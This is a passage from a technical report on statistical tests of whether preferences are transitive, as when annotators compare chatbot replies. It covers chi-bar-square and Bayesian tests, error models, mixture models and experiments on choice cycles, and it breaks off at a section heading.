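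A proper test has to determine whether the violations are larger than chance would produce. Most tests assume that the answers are independent and that the probabilities don't drift during the experiment. With five options, these assumptions mean the researcher has to estimate only ten probabilities, one per pair, instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers.

Decoy questions like Tversky's make independence more plausible. Regenwetter and colleagues also used decoys in their own experiment. Among the trials from any one set of gambles, they never repeated a pair within five trials or showed the same gamble in two consecutive trials.

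The test must also cover every triple. Five options form ten triples and 20 possible cycles, but some researchers have tested only the cycle their theory predicted. Failing to find that cycle does not rule out the other 19.

Testing each pair separately instead raises the risk of false alarms. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real preferences hard to detect. With 20 answers per pair, an option must win at least 15 times to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and at least 17 times after the correction. An annotator who picks it 75% of the time would reach 15 wins in 62% of experiments but 17 wins in only 23%. Confirming a cycle of three preferences this strong requires all three pairs to pass, which would happen in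 24% of experiments without the correction and about 1% with it.

A joint test avoids this by measuring how well the condition fits all the answers together. The researcher first finds the probabilities that make the observed answers most likely, which are simply the observed proportions. The next step is to find the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy the condition for every triple. The test statistic compares the two likelihoods:

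G² = 2 × [log-likelihood without the condition − log-likelihood with the condition]

If the observed proportions satisfy the condition, G² is zero and no test is needed. Otherwise, a larger G² means a worse fit. For example, suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 12 answers to 8. The smallest change that satisfies weak transitivity is moving one of the three probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5, which gives a G² of 0.81.

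The joint test also takes the size of each violation into account, unlike a count of cycles. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, two sets of answers with two cycles each among the majority choices significantly violated weak transitivity, while three others with four cycles each fitted it well.

Regenwetter and colleagues estimated how often such a test would detect a true violation of the triangle inequality. They randomly drew 1,000 sets of probabilities that violate the inequality for five options, and simulated 20 answers per pair. The test rejected the inequality in 76.6% of cases. Many random violations are large, so the test would detect slight ones less often.

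### The boundary problem

Researchers usually compare a statistic like G² with the chi-square distribution. This works when the hypothesis gives an exact value, such as p(x,y) = 1/2, because the observed proportion can deviate from it in either direction. The transitivity conditions only set limits, so only deviations beyond those limits count as evidence against them.

Suppose the hypothesis is that two probabilities are both at least one half, and both are exactly one half. Each observed proportion will fall on the allowed side about half the time, in which case it adds nothing to G². In a quarter of experiments, neither proportion contributes and G² is zero. One contributes in half of them, and both contribute in the remaining quarter. The correct reference distribution is therefore a mixture of zero (weight 1/4), chi-square with one degree of freedom (1/2) and chi-square with two (1/4),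 known as a chi-bar-square distribution. Its 5% cut-off is 4.23, compared with 5.99 for an ordinary chi-square with two degrees of freedom, so the ordinary cut-off would miss some real violations.

In a real test, the weights depend on how many limits meet at the best-fitting probabilities, and at what angles. For weak transitivity with three options, the most cautious reference distribution is half zero and half chi-square with one degree of freedom. The 12-to-8 cycle then has a p-value of roughly 0.2, so it isn't significant. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of the violations of weak transitivity in Tversky's 1969 experiment remained significant after a 1985 reanalysis used the correct reference distribution.

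A non-significant result doesn't show that the annotator is transitive, since there may be too few answers to detect a violation. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the test by assuming that weak transitivity fails unless the data provide enough evidence to reject this. The statistic measures how far the observed proportions are from the nearest set of probabilities that breaks the condition, and the 5% cut-off is again 4.23.

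With 20 answers per pair, the example from the start of this section gives:

| p(x,y), p(y,z), p(x,z) | Statistic | Above 4.23? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.81 | no |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.75 | 5.2 | yes |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 | 10.8 | yes |

With the first set of proportions, the researcher would need a little over 100 answers per pair to confirm weak transitivity. The cut-off is also a large-sample approximation, and Toyoda's simulations start at 100, so the results for 20 answers per pair are only a rough guide.

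Adding options doesn't raise the maximum false-positive rate of Toyoda's test, because every triple has to pass. But a single triple close to the boundary can prevent the researcher from confirming transitivity for the whole set. The test also requires the same number of answers for every pair, which many annotation datasets don't have.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis can test the condition without a chi-bar-square distribution. Heck and Davis-Stober describe one method in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018). The researcher starts with a prior distribution over the annotator's possible choice probabilities and calculates what share of it satisfies the condition, then updates the distribution with the observed answers and recalculates the share. The new share divided by the old one is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favor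 the condition over a model with no restrictions.

If all combinations of choice probabilities for three options are equally likely before the data are seen, weak transitivity has a 75% probability of holding. After the 12-to-8 cycle, that probability falls to about 46%, so the Bayes factor is 0.46/0.75, or 0.62. Comparing the two possibilities directly, the data favor a cycle over weak transitivity by about 3.5 to 1. The classical test didn't reject weak transitivity with the same data. These results are compatible because evidence can favor a cycle without being strong enough to reject weak transitivity. Birnbaum and Gutierrez describe a similar disagreement about Tversky's data, in which a Bayesian reanalysis found violations of weak transitivity after the classical analysis had not.

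The Bayes factor can also support transitivity, but the maximum support depends on how restrictive the condition is. With three options, the share of probability sets that satisfy weak transitivity can rise only from 75% to 100%, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1.33. With five options, the limit is about 8.5 for weak transitivity and about 20 for the triangle inequality. For more complicated conditions, a computer estimates the shares by drawing many random sets of probabilities. Heck and Davis-Stober provide free software for this and apply it to a model with 75,834 inequalities.

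The result also depends on the prior. A uniform prior assumes that a choice probability near 0.95 is as likely as one near 0.5, but if the options are three similar replies from the same chatbot, probabilities near 0.5 are probably more common. With more prior weight near 0.5, the 12-to-8 results would be more likely to reflect chance, and the odds in favor of a cycle would fall below 3.5 to 1.

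## The view that cycles are mistakes around one stable order

On this view, an annotator has one transitive order of the options and usually answers according to it, but sometimes misreads a reply, loses concentration or misjudges a close comparison. Mistakes should be most common when two options are nearly equal in value, because the difference between them is then hard to judge. Occasionally the mistakes produce a cycle. The annotator's preferences aren't cyclic, so the cycle should usually disappear when the annotator answers the same questions again.

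A cycle often disappears when a person answers the same questions again. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked 314 psychology students to choose between gambles that had produced many cycles in earlier research. Each question came up twice, with other questions in between. About 8% of the students gave the expected cycle in one set of answers and 7% gave it in the other, but only 0.6% gave it in both.

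### How often mistakes produce cycles

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, and answers each pair wrongly with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Two combinations of answers produce a cycle:

- The annotator gets A-B and B-C right but wrongly picks C over A. This has probability (1 − e)²e.
- The annotator gets A-B and B-C wrong but correctly picks A over C. This has probability e²(1 − e).

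Adding them gives

e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% therefore produces a cycle in 9% of rounds, and an error rate of 30% produces one in 21%. The cycle rate is highest, at 25%, when the error rate is 50%, which is equivalent to tossing a coin for each pair. When e is small, the cycle rate is almost the same as the error rate, so an annotator who produces a cycle in one round out of 20 may be making mistakes on only about 5% of pairs.

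A single error rate doesn't fit the idea that close comparisons cause most of the mistakes, though. If the rates for the three pairs are e(AB), e(BC) and e(AC), the two cycles have these probabilities:

A beats B, B beats C, C beats A: [1 − e(AB)] × [1 − e(BC)] × e(AC)

B beats A, C beats B, A beats C: e(AB) × e(BC) × [1 − e(AC)]

The balance between them depends heavily on which pairs are difficult:

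| Situation | Error rates for A-B, B-C, A-C | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | The reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally difficult | 10%, 10%, 10% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Bradley-Terry model with scores 2, 1, 0 | 27%, 27%, 12% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| A and C very easy to tell apart | 30%, 30%, 1% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| A and C hard to compare | 1%, 9%, 31% | 27.9% | 0.06% |

The annotator has the same transitive order in every case, but only the Bradley-Terry model makes the two cycles equally common. Mistakes between A and C should usually be rare because they are furthest apart in value, but A and C may also be the least alike and so hard to compare, like the bicycle and the pony.

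If every error rate is below 50%, mistakes by a transitive annotator can't produce cycles in more than half of all rounds, whichever pairs are difficult.

### Cycles that mostly run in one direction

The economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran several experiments in which one cycle was much more common than its reverse. *Non-transitive Choice* (Humphrey, 1998) describes one by Starmer and Sugden with three options: a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Of the participants, 12.2% chose the £8 gamble over the £18 gamble, the certain £4 over the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble over the certain £4. Only 2.2% gave the reverse cycle. Regret theory predicts the more common cycle by assuming that people try to avoid missing out on a much larger prize.

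Mistakes could still be responsible because, as Birnbaum and Schmidt point out, random mistakes can produce one cycle more often than its reverse. Suppose every participant had preferred the certain £4 to the £8 gamble and the £8 gamble to the £18 gamble. An error rate of 17% on every pair would then have produced the common cycle 11.7% of the time and its reverse 2.4% of the time, which is close to what happened.

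This simple version can't be right, because about 75 of the 90 participants would then have chosen the certain £4 over the £18 gamble, and only 49 did. A realistic model has to let orders differ between people as well as error rates between pairs.

Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, fitted a model of this kind to data from the first of two new experiments, estimating an error rate for each choice and the share of people with each pattern of preferences. Allowing some people to have cyclic preferences did no better than assuming everyone was transitive. The second experiment gave similar evidence, and they concluded that the cycles came from random error.

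A good fit is limited evidence for a model, because a model with different assumptions can reproduce the same cycles. Birnbaum and Schmidt show this with data from Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in which 46 of 200 people gave one cycle and nobody gave the reverse. A model with equal error rates fits perfectly if 23% of the people have a cyclic preference. A model in which everyone is transitive also reproduces the 46 cycles, with error rates of 1%, 9% and 31%.

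A researcher can't choose between these models from the data alone because both have too many unknowns. The counts for the eight possible patterns must add up to the number of participants, so only seven are independent. The full model has ten unknowns (three error rates and seven independent shares), and removing the two cyclic preferences still leaves eight unknowns. The researcher has to assume something about the error rates or estimate them separately, for example by repeating each question.

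### Are the error rates too high?

Regenwetter and colleagues object that Sopher and Gigliotti needed large error rates, some above 25%, to explain the cycles. They accept treating variation as error when someone answers very consistently. But people often choose each option in a pair about half the time, and Regenwetter and colleagues find a theory that allows error rates close to 50% "unsatisfying". If an annotator picks A over B 55% of the time, it isn't obvious why the other 45% of choices should count as mistakes.

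Someone who holds this view can reply that it predicts high error rates for close comparisons. Birnbaum also used repeated questions to estimate error rates for Butler and Pogrebna's gambles, with a model that allowed cyclic preferences. Eight of the 33 estimates were above 25%, and the highest was 41%. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that high error rates aren't just an artifact of assuming transitive preferences.

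A high error rate can also be tested by showing people the same pair twice. If they answer a pair wrongly 31% of the time, 43% of them (2 × 0.31 × 0.69) should give a different answer the second time. If far fewer do, mistakes can't account for the cycles.

Butler and Pogrebna's data also contain evidence against this view. For one set of gambles, 59 out of 100 people first gave the same cycle, which exceeds the 50% limit for transitive people. The excess could be luck, since a true rate of 50% would produce 59 or more cycles about 4% of the time. But even a rate of 50% would require everyone to choose at random on one pair and never make a mistake on the other two. Birnbaum's reanalysis found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in this set and two of the other ten.

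### Asking people whether they made a mistake

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people to judge their own choices. They count a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person wouldn't maintain the violation after understanding the rule and what it implies for those choices.

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw abstract rules and decided whether each rule should make choices for them. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would automatically choose A over C. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Finally, the experimenters showed them every conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so they had a reason to take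 them seriously.

Transitivity was popular. 83% of participants accepted it, but 43% of those who did went on to violate it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included an opposite rule, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only 11% accepted this demand for cycles. Participants resolved conflicts with the two rules very differently:

| Response to a conflict | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Opposite rule (22 conflicts) |
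|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed the choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

When people's choices conflicted with transitivity and they changed either the choices or their acceptance of the rule, but not both, they nearly always changed the choices. Nobody rearranged transitive choices into a cycle to satisfy the opposite rule, so people weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

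Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, examined 86 works that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's result and found that 64% used it as evidence that people regard such violations as mistakes or are willing to correct them. They then reanalyzed the data, allowing for multiple conflicts from the same person. Of the six rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested, only two clearly led people to revise their choices more often than the opposite rule did: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who chooses A from A, B and C also chooses A over B when C is unavailable.

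Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 participants, but they tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives because too few people had accepted and then broken the opposite of transitivity for a practical comparison. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference was statistically significant, but the 21% rate was far below the 71% that the same measure gives for the original laboratory experiment.

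The figures for transitivity are therefore still based on 41 conflicts, which may not be typical. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one lottery clearly had a better average payoff and a lower risk of a poor result than the others. Anyone who violated transitivity in those tests had probably not been paying attention and would be quick to correct the mistake. People might be less willing to call a cycle a mistake when the options involve real trade-offs.

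### An experiment with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive. A sensible rule may seem more appealing next to its absurd opposite, and participants saw no reason to break it. Herweg and colleagues removed the opposite rules and used lotteries for which avoiding regret could be a reason to choose in a cycle. They also let participants review all their choices, even if they had never accepted the rule.

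They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the rule and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. Of the 41 participants whose violations of transitivity fell clearly into one of these groups, 30 (73%) had violated it intentionally. In a separate group of 112 people who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, the intentional share was 83%.

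Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had first accepted transitivity, which excluded anyone who rejected it and then chose in a cycle. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43%, which isn't significantly different from half. The 2024 version by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues had the same main results but included the claim that they would also hold under Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach. In the revised version, the effect of the restriction is one of the main findings.

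However, including everyone may overstate how often violations are deliberate. In 71% of the cases counted as intentional across the experiment's four rules, participants had turned the rule down at the start and never changed their minds. Some people turn down a rule that will choose for them because they like to make their own choices, not because they disagree with it. Participants also had to click a button before they could revise anything, so doing nothing was the easiest option.

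The violation rate was 31% among people who turned down transitivity and 27% among those who accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If turning it down were a sign of cyclic preferences, the gap should have been larger. It seems unlikely that such similar rates came mostly from deliberate choice in one group and mostly from mistakes in the other.

### What a revision says about the original choice

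A cycle that people are glad to correct may still not have come from random error. Nielsen and Rehbeck take no position on what causes the mistakes, and their definition includes systematic ones.

Birnbaum and Schmidt describe a possible example in the gambles that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden used. When people compared gambles A and B, the display listed B's $7.50 prize twice, with chances of 40% and 30%. When they compared B with C, it listed the prize once, with a chance of 70%. The display of A changed in a similar way. According to one transitive model of choice, listing a prize twice changes how much people value the gamble:

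| Comparison | Values under the model | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.33 and 5.33 | B |
| B and C | 3.79 and 5.00 | C |
| A and C | 5.01 and 5.00 | A |

Someone who followed this model exactly would choose in a cycle every time, without random error or a cyclic preference. They might well call the cycle a mistake if they learned that both displays described the same gamble. The model probably isn't the whole explanation, since Starmer and Sugden found almost as large a difference between the two cycles (11.1% against 3.3%) after they made the displays consistent. Humphrey, however, questions whether the groups were comparable.

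Asking an annotator to compare the replies again helps only with random mistakes. An annotator who always overlooks the same flaw will repeat the same cycle. Pointing out the flaw, or showing all three replies together, would be more likely to help.

People may also revise their choices because they don't want to look inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to limit this pressure by telling participants that there were no right or wrong answers and by making it just as acceptable to drop the rule as to change their choices. Including the opposite rule helps check whether participants blindly obey any rule, but it can't rule out embarrassment, because people are embarrassed to be caught breaking a sensible rule in a way they aren't with an absurd one.

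A revision could also create an order that didn't exist before. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up, which tested a different rule, one participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed them all to follow it. This fits the idea that mistakes happen in close comparisons, but the participant may instead have had no settled preference between those lotteries and used the rule to decide.

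If an annotator has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, changing any one of these answers removes the cycle, but each change leaves a different order. Changing the last answer gives A, B, C, while changing the first gives B, C, A. A revision therefore shows that the annotator wants their choices to be transitive, but not that they held one particular order from the start. It would be stronger evidence of a stable order if the annotator later arrived at the same order again without seeing the earlier answers.

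## The view that each choice follows a transitive order that changes over time

An annotator can contradict an earlier answer without making a mistake. Someone with hundreds of chatbot replies to read might prefer brief ones in the morning and thorough ones in the afternoon, when fewer replies remain. If each answer follows the annotator's order of preference at that moment, answers from different moments can form a cycle even if each order is transitive.

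Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Jim, a graduate student who meets his advisor three times a week. Each time, he lets her choose between two of three places, the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Each pair comes up 30 times. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A 20 times each, or two thirds of the time. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, and Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

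The advisor explains that she always picks the place closer to where she teaches that day:

| Day | Teaches next to | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | Business library | B, C, A |
| Friday | Coffee shop | C, A, B |

This is Condorcet's voting example with days instead of voters, so she makes each of the three choices on two days out of three.

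Jim was thinking of switching to another advisor, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These figures break the triangle inequality, so nobody could produce them by always going to the nearest place, even though they look more orderly.

### The mixture model

Regenwetter and colleagues turn the story into a mixture model, in which the chance of picking x over y is the total probability of the orders that rank x above y:

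p(x,y) = Σ P(r), summed over every order r that ranks x above y

Here P(r) is the probability that the annotator holds order r when answering. Jim's advisor holds each of her three orders a third of the time, so p(A,B) = P(ABC) + P(ACB) + P(CAB) = 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3.

The model has no error rate, so if an annotator picks A over B 55% of the time, the other 45% of answers are also genuine preferences. The model therefore avoids the very high error rates that Regenwetter and colleagues dislike in the stable-order account.

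Options can still have scores without a fixed order. An equivalent version of the model, dating from 1960, gives every option a score that varies from moment to moment, and the annotator picks whichever option has the higher score at the time. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the scores vary in a particular way.

The model uses the same probabilities P(r) for every pair, so the order can't depend on which pair is on the screen. Without this restriction, the model would rule nothing out, because an annotator could hold a different order for each question and produce any cycle. The restriction means that the boiler example from the start of this report doesn't fit the model if seeing A next to C makes the annotator care about detail.

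How often cycles appear also depends on how quickly the order changes. If Jim asked his advisor about all three pairs on the same day, her answers would never form a cycle. If she answered each question on a randomly chosen teaching day, they would form one a third of the time (8/27 for the cycle Jim noticed and 1/27 for its reverse). No mixture of transitive orders can produce cycles more than a third of the time when each answer comes from a separate random draw. If an annotator's answers are cyclic in well over a third of many rounds, they therefore need a different explanation.

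### The linear ordering polytope

To test the model, a researcher needs to know which choice probabilities a mixture of orders can produce. With three options, the probabilities p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) mark a point inside a cube. The cube's eight corners are the patterns of someone who always gives the same answers:

| Pattern | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
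| Order B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Order C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Order A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Order C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The reverse cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mixture of orders is a weighted average of the six transitive corners, and the set of all such averages is called the linear ordering polytope. The sum is 1 or 2 at every transitive corner, so it lies between 1 and 2 for any mixture. This condition is the triangle inequality. It cuts a pyramid off the cube at each of the two cyclic corners. Each pyramid has a sixth of the cube's volume, so two thirds remain.

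The point for Jim's advisor, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), lies exactly on one of the cut faces. Any average of points in the polytope is also in the polytope. The set of points that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity doesn't have this property, so an average of three transitive orders can violate it.

With five options, the polytope has 120 corners in ten dimensions. With six or more, the triangle inequalities no longer describe it completely. Suppose an annotator always picks A over E and F, B over D and F, and C over D and E, and is split 50-50 on every other pair. These choices satisfy all the triangle inequalities. But whenever D ranks above A, B must rank above E, because B ranks above D and A ranks above E. C must rank above F for the same reason. By symmetry, at most one of these can be true at any moment: D is above A, E is above B, or F is above C. Their probabilities can't add up to more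 than 100%, but in this annotator's choices they add up to 150%, so no mixture of transitive orders can produce these choices.

Listing every such condition is practical only for small sets. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, good algorithms can check whether a particular point lies inside such a shape without the full list. For a set of thirty replies, checking only the triangle inequalities would miss some violations.

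### An experiment with 18 students

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the model on 18 undergraduates whom they hadn't screened for inconsistency. Each student chose among three sets of five gambles:

- an updated version of the gambles from Tversky's 1969 experiment, ranging from a 46% chance of $22.40 to a 29% chance of $28
- cash gambles that all had the same average payoff of $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder
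- gambles for gift certificates, such as 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches

In every set, the gambles with better prizes had lower odds of winning. Each student answered every pair 20 times and made 818 choices in total, including practice questions and decoys. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real.

The 18 students and three sets gave 54 datasets. According to the article's text, 23 of these fitted the model perfectly, but its results table shows 36, and Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, found 37 when they refitted the model with newer software. Only two datasets violated the model significantly. If the model were true for everyone, a 5% test would produce up to 2.7 false alarms on average, so Regenwetter and colleagues see no reason to reject the model. However, both violations came from the same student and had p-values of 0.01 or less, so they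 may not be due to chance.

They also counted cycles, after grouping each student's first answers to the ten pairs into one round, the second answers into another, and so on. This gave each data set 20 rounds of ten triples. The two sets that violated the model had 29 and 46 cycles, while the other 52 had from 0 to 55. Six of the perfect fits had more than 29 cycles, so a high count is a poor guide to whether the model fits.

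Coin tossing would produce 50 cycles on average, so the student with 55 was about as cyclic as someone choosing at random. The mixture model can fit a coin-tosser perfectly, because a person who held every possible order equally often would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a person had any order in mind.

Low power in general doesn't explain the good fit. In the simulation described earlier, the test detected 76.6% of randomly drawn violations, and none of the 1,000 simulated data sets fell inside the polytope by chance. But if a person's cyclic preferences average out to a point inside the polytope, the test has essentially no power to detect them, however many answers the researcher collects.

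### Changing orders or one order with errors?

A good fit for the mixture model doesn't show that people's orders changed either. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* compares it with weak stochastic transitivity on the same 54 sets of data:

| Result | Sets of data |
|---|---|
| No significant violation of either condition | 49 |
| Significant violation of weak transitivity only | 3 |
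| Significant violation of the triangle inequality only | 2 |

In 34 of the 49 sets, the observed proportions satisfied both conditions exactly. One stable order with occasional errors could explain those sets as well as a changing order could. Only the three sets that violated weak transitivity seem to require a changing order, and false alarms alone could produce about three violations.

One of the three is also a possible case of cyclic preference. The student chose gamble C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85% of the time, E over D 90% of the time, and then B over E 80% of the time. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that this student gave all four answers in 12 of the 20 rounds. If the answers were independent draws from a mixture of transitive orders, the expected share of such rounds would be at most 31.6%, and the chance of 12 or more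 would be 0.8%. Birnbaum cautions that the pattern may not be real, since there are five ways to choose four gambles from five. When Cha and colleagues dropped the first four answers to each pair in case the student was still warming up, the violation of the triangle inequality became significant (p = 0.01).

Different people may need different models, as the title of Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (2014) suggests. For example, treating variation as error is less convincing for an annotator whose choices divide into long runs that follow different orders. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober argue that studies of transitivity have reached conflicting conclusions because the studies model variation in choices differently. They therefore ask in what way transitivity holds, and how robustly, as well as whether it holds.

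### The reanalysis of group data

Regenwetter and colleagues also applied the model to 107 data sets from earlier studies, each of which pooled the choices of many participants. Only 12 fell outside the polytope, 4 of them significantly. About five false positives would be unsurprising with that many tests.

Like other pooled data, these results are weak evidence about individuals, because the mixture model also fits a group whose members each hold a different fixed order. Regenwetter and colleagues give these results little weight because some of the studies let participants review and revise earlier answers.

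Birnbaum adds that differences between people make the pooled answers dependent on each other. In one experiment by Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 327 people answered the same question twice. If the two answers were independent, about 181 people would have given the same answer both times, but 256 did. The pooled answers therefore don't behave like independent draws from one set of orders.

### What choice proportions can't show

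Birnbaum's main objection is that Regenwetter and colleagues looked only at how often a person chose each option in a pair, and not at which answers occurred together. Birnbaum gives an example with two imaginary people who each answer three questions in 100 rounds:

| Answers in a round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Order C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Order B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
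| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0 | 66 |
| The reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| **Share choosing A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Share choosing B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Share choosing C over A** | 67% | 66% |

The first person, much like Jim's advisor, is transitive in every round, while the second is never transitive. Their choice proportions are almost identical and satisfy the triangle inequality, so Regenwetter and colleagues' method would classify both people as transitive.

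Complete rounds make it easy to tell the two people apart, but only because each person's answers within a round depend on one another. If every answer were an independent draw, the rounds would contain no information beyond the proportions. A researcher could then legitimately analyze only the proportions, but could not work out how often the person held each order or whether some of the preferences were cyclic. If the answers are not independent, the mixture of preferences may be identifiable, but a researcher who keeps only the proportions discards the evidence needed to identify it.

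Birnbaum also objects that the model does not allow for mistakes. People occasionally choose a gamble that is obviously worse in every respect, such as a coin flip for $84 or $10 over a coin flip for $95 or $12. Anyone using the mixture model has to either treat this as a real preference at that moment or reject the theory that people prefer more money. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that combining changing orders with errors may be useful, but note that allowing for errors would only reduce the already small number of significant violations.

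### Are successive answers independent?

Birnbaum checked the independence assumption with the students' data from the updated Tversky gambles. If a student's answers are independent and the probabilities stay the same, rounds close together should be no more alike than rounds far apart. For 15 of the 18 students, closer rounds were more alike. Under independence, that would happen about 0.4% of the time.

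Such a pattern could come from a transitive order that changes gradually. In Birnbaum's illustration, a person's sensitivity to differences in the odds slowly falls during the experiment. The person starts by preferring the safest gamble and ends by preferring the riskiest:

| Stage | Order of the five gambles, from safest (A) to riskiest (E) |
|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D, E |
| Later | B, C, A, D, E |
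| Later still | D, C, E, B, A |
| End | E, D, C, B, A |

Birnbaum's evidence counts against the idea that people draw an order independently for each choice, but it fits the broader idea that people have a transitive order that changes over time.

Cha and colleagues, who include Regenwetter, reply that their statistical test needs independence but the mixture model doesn't. If the probabilities of the orders change over time, the average choice probabilities still lie inside the polytope, because any average of points in the polytope does.

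They also argue that the students' answers pass an existing test of independence. For each student and pair, the test counts how often the answer switched from one presentation to the next. Someone who chooses 50-50 at random should switch about 9.5 times in 20 answers, while someone who picks A ten times and then B ten times switches only once. About 3% of the 540 tests gave a significant result, which is no more than chance would produce.

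Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, answers that testing one pair at a time can't detect links between pairs. Suppose Jim's advisor taught in a randomly chosen building each day, and Jim asked about all three pairs every day. Across days, her answers about any one pair would look like independent draws. But her three answers from any one day would always form a transitive order, which independent draws wouldn't always do.

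Birnbaum had by then proposed two tests that combine all the pairs. One checks whether answers differ more between rounds that are further apart. The other checks whether the number of changed answers varies too much from one pair of rounds to another, as it would if a change of order altered many answers at once. Cha and colleagues object that the tests' false-alarm rates are unreliable and that no student failed the same test in all three sets of gambles. But in their own simulations, tests at the 5% level gave false alarms between 4.2% and 6.4% of the time. When they applied the tests to the students' data, 29 of 108 results were significant, where chance would produce about five. Few students would be expected to fail consistently with only 20 answers per pair. When Birnbaum combined the three sets of gambles, answers from closer rounds were more alike for 17 of the 18 students. The evidence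 from this experiment favors Birnbaum's view that the answers weren't independent.

Cha and colleagues have a stronger objection to Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person's preferences can change only between rounds, even though the researcher decides where each round begins and the participant doesn't know. In the students' experiment, some pairs came up a second time before others had appeared once, so the rounds overlapped. Cha and colleagues show that if preferences could change at any moment, a true-and-error model could fit any data. Birnbaum accepts that fixed preferences within a round may be only an approximation. But he shows that if rounds are properly separated and the researcher asks each question more than once within each round, data can contradict the model, which makes it testable.

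Birnbaum also cites experiments with Jeffrey Bahra that separated the rounds with other tasks. Of 136 participants, 18 reversed all 20 answers between one round and another at least once. If answers were independent, a complete reversal between any two given rounds would happen less than once in a million times. One person reversed all 60 answers across three sets of questions. A few participants in this research followed one transitive order perfectly for at least two rounds and later followed the opposite order just as consistently.

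These complete reversals are the most direct evidence that some people's orders change. They also suggest that an order can last for many questions, whereas one version of the mixture model draws a new order for every answer. Cha and colleagues' point about drift still stands, so a true violation of the triangle inequality remains evidence against any changing mixture of transitive orders, as long as the changes don't depend on which pair the annotator sees. To look for a change of order, a researcher needs to know when the annotator gave each answer, not just the total wins for each pair.

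## The view that some preferences really are cyclic

People often compare two options one attribute at a time. An annotator might ask which reply is more accurate and then which is shorter, without forming an overall judgment of either. Comparisons like these needn't produce a single ranking. On this view, an annotator can choose in a cycle without making a mistake or changing their mind, and would give the same answers tomorrow.

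In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) explains why people might choose this way. Comparing two candidates' intelligence is easier than combining one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability into an overall value. Comparing by attribute also lets people cancel out differences that are about equal. A house buyer might decide that one house's better style makes up for the other's better location, and then only have to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money. Tversky expected people to compare by attribute more often when they see one attribute at a time, as in a political campaign that covers the issues one by one. That fits the more recent finding that people choose more transitively when the layout makes it easy to take in each option as a whole.

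### Ignoring small differences

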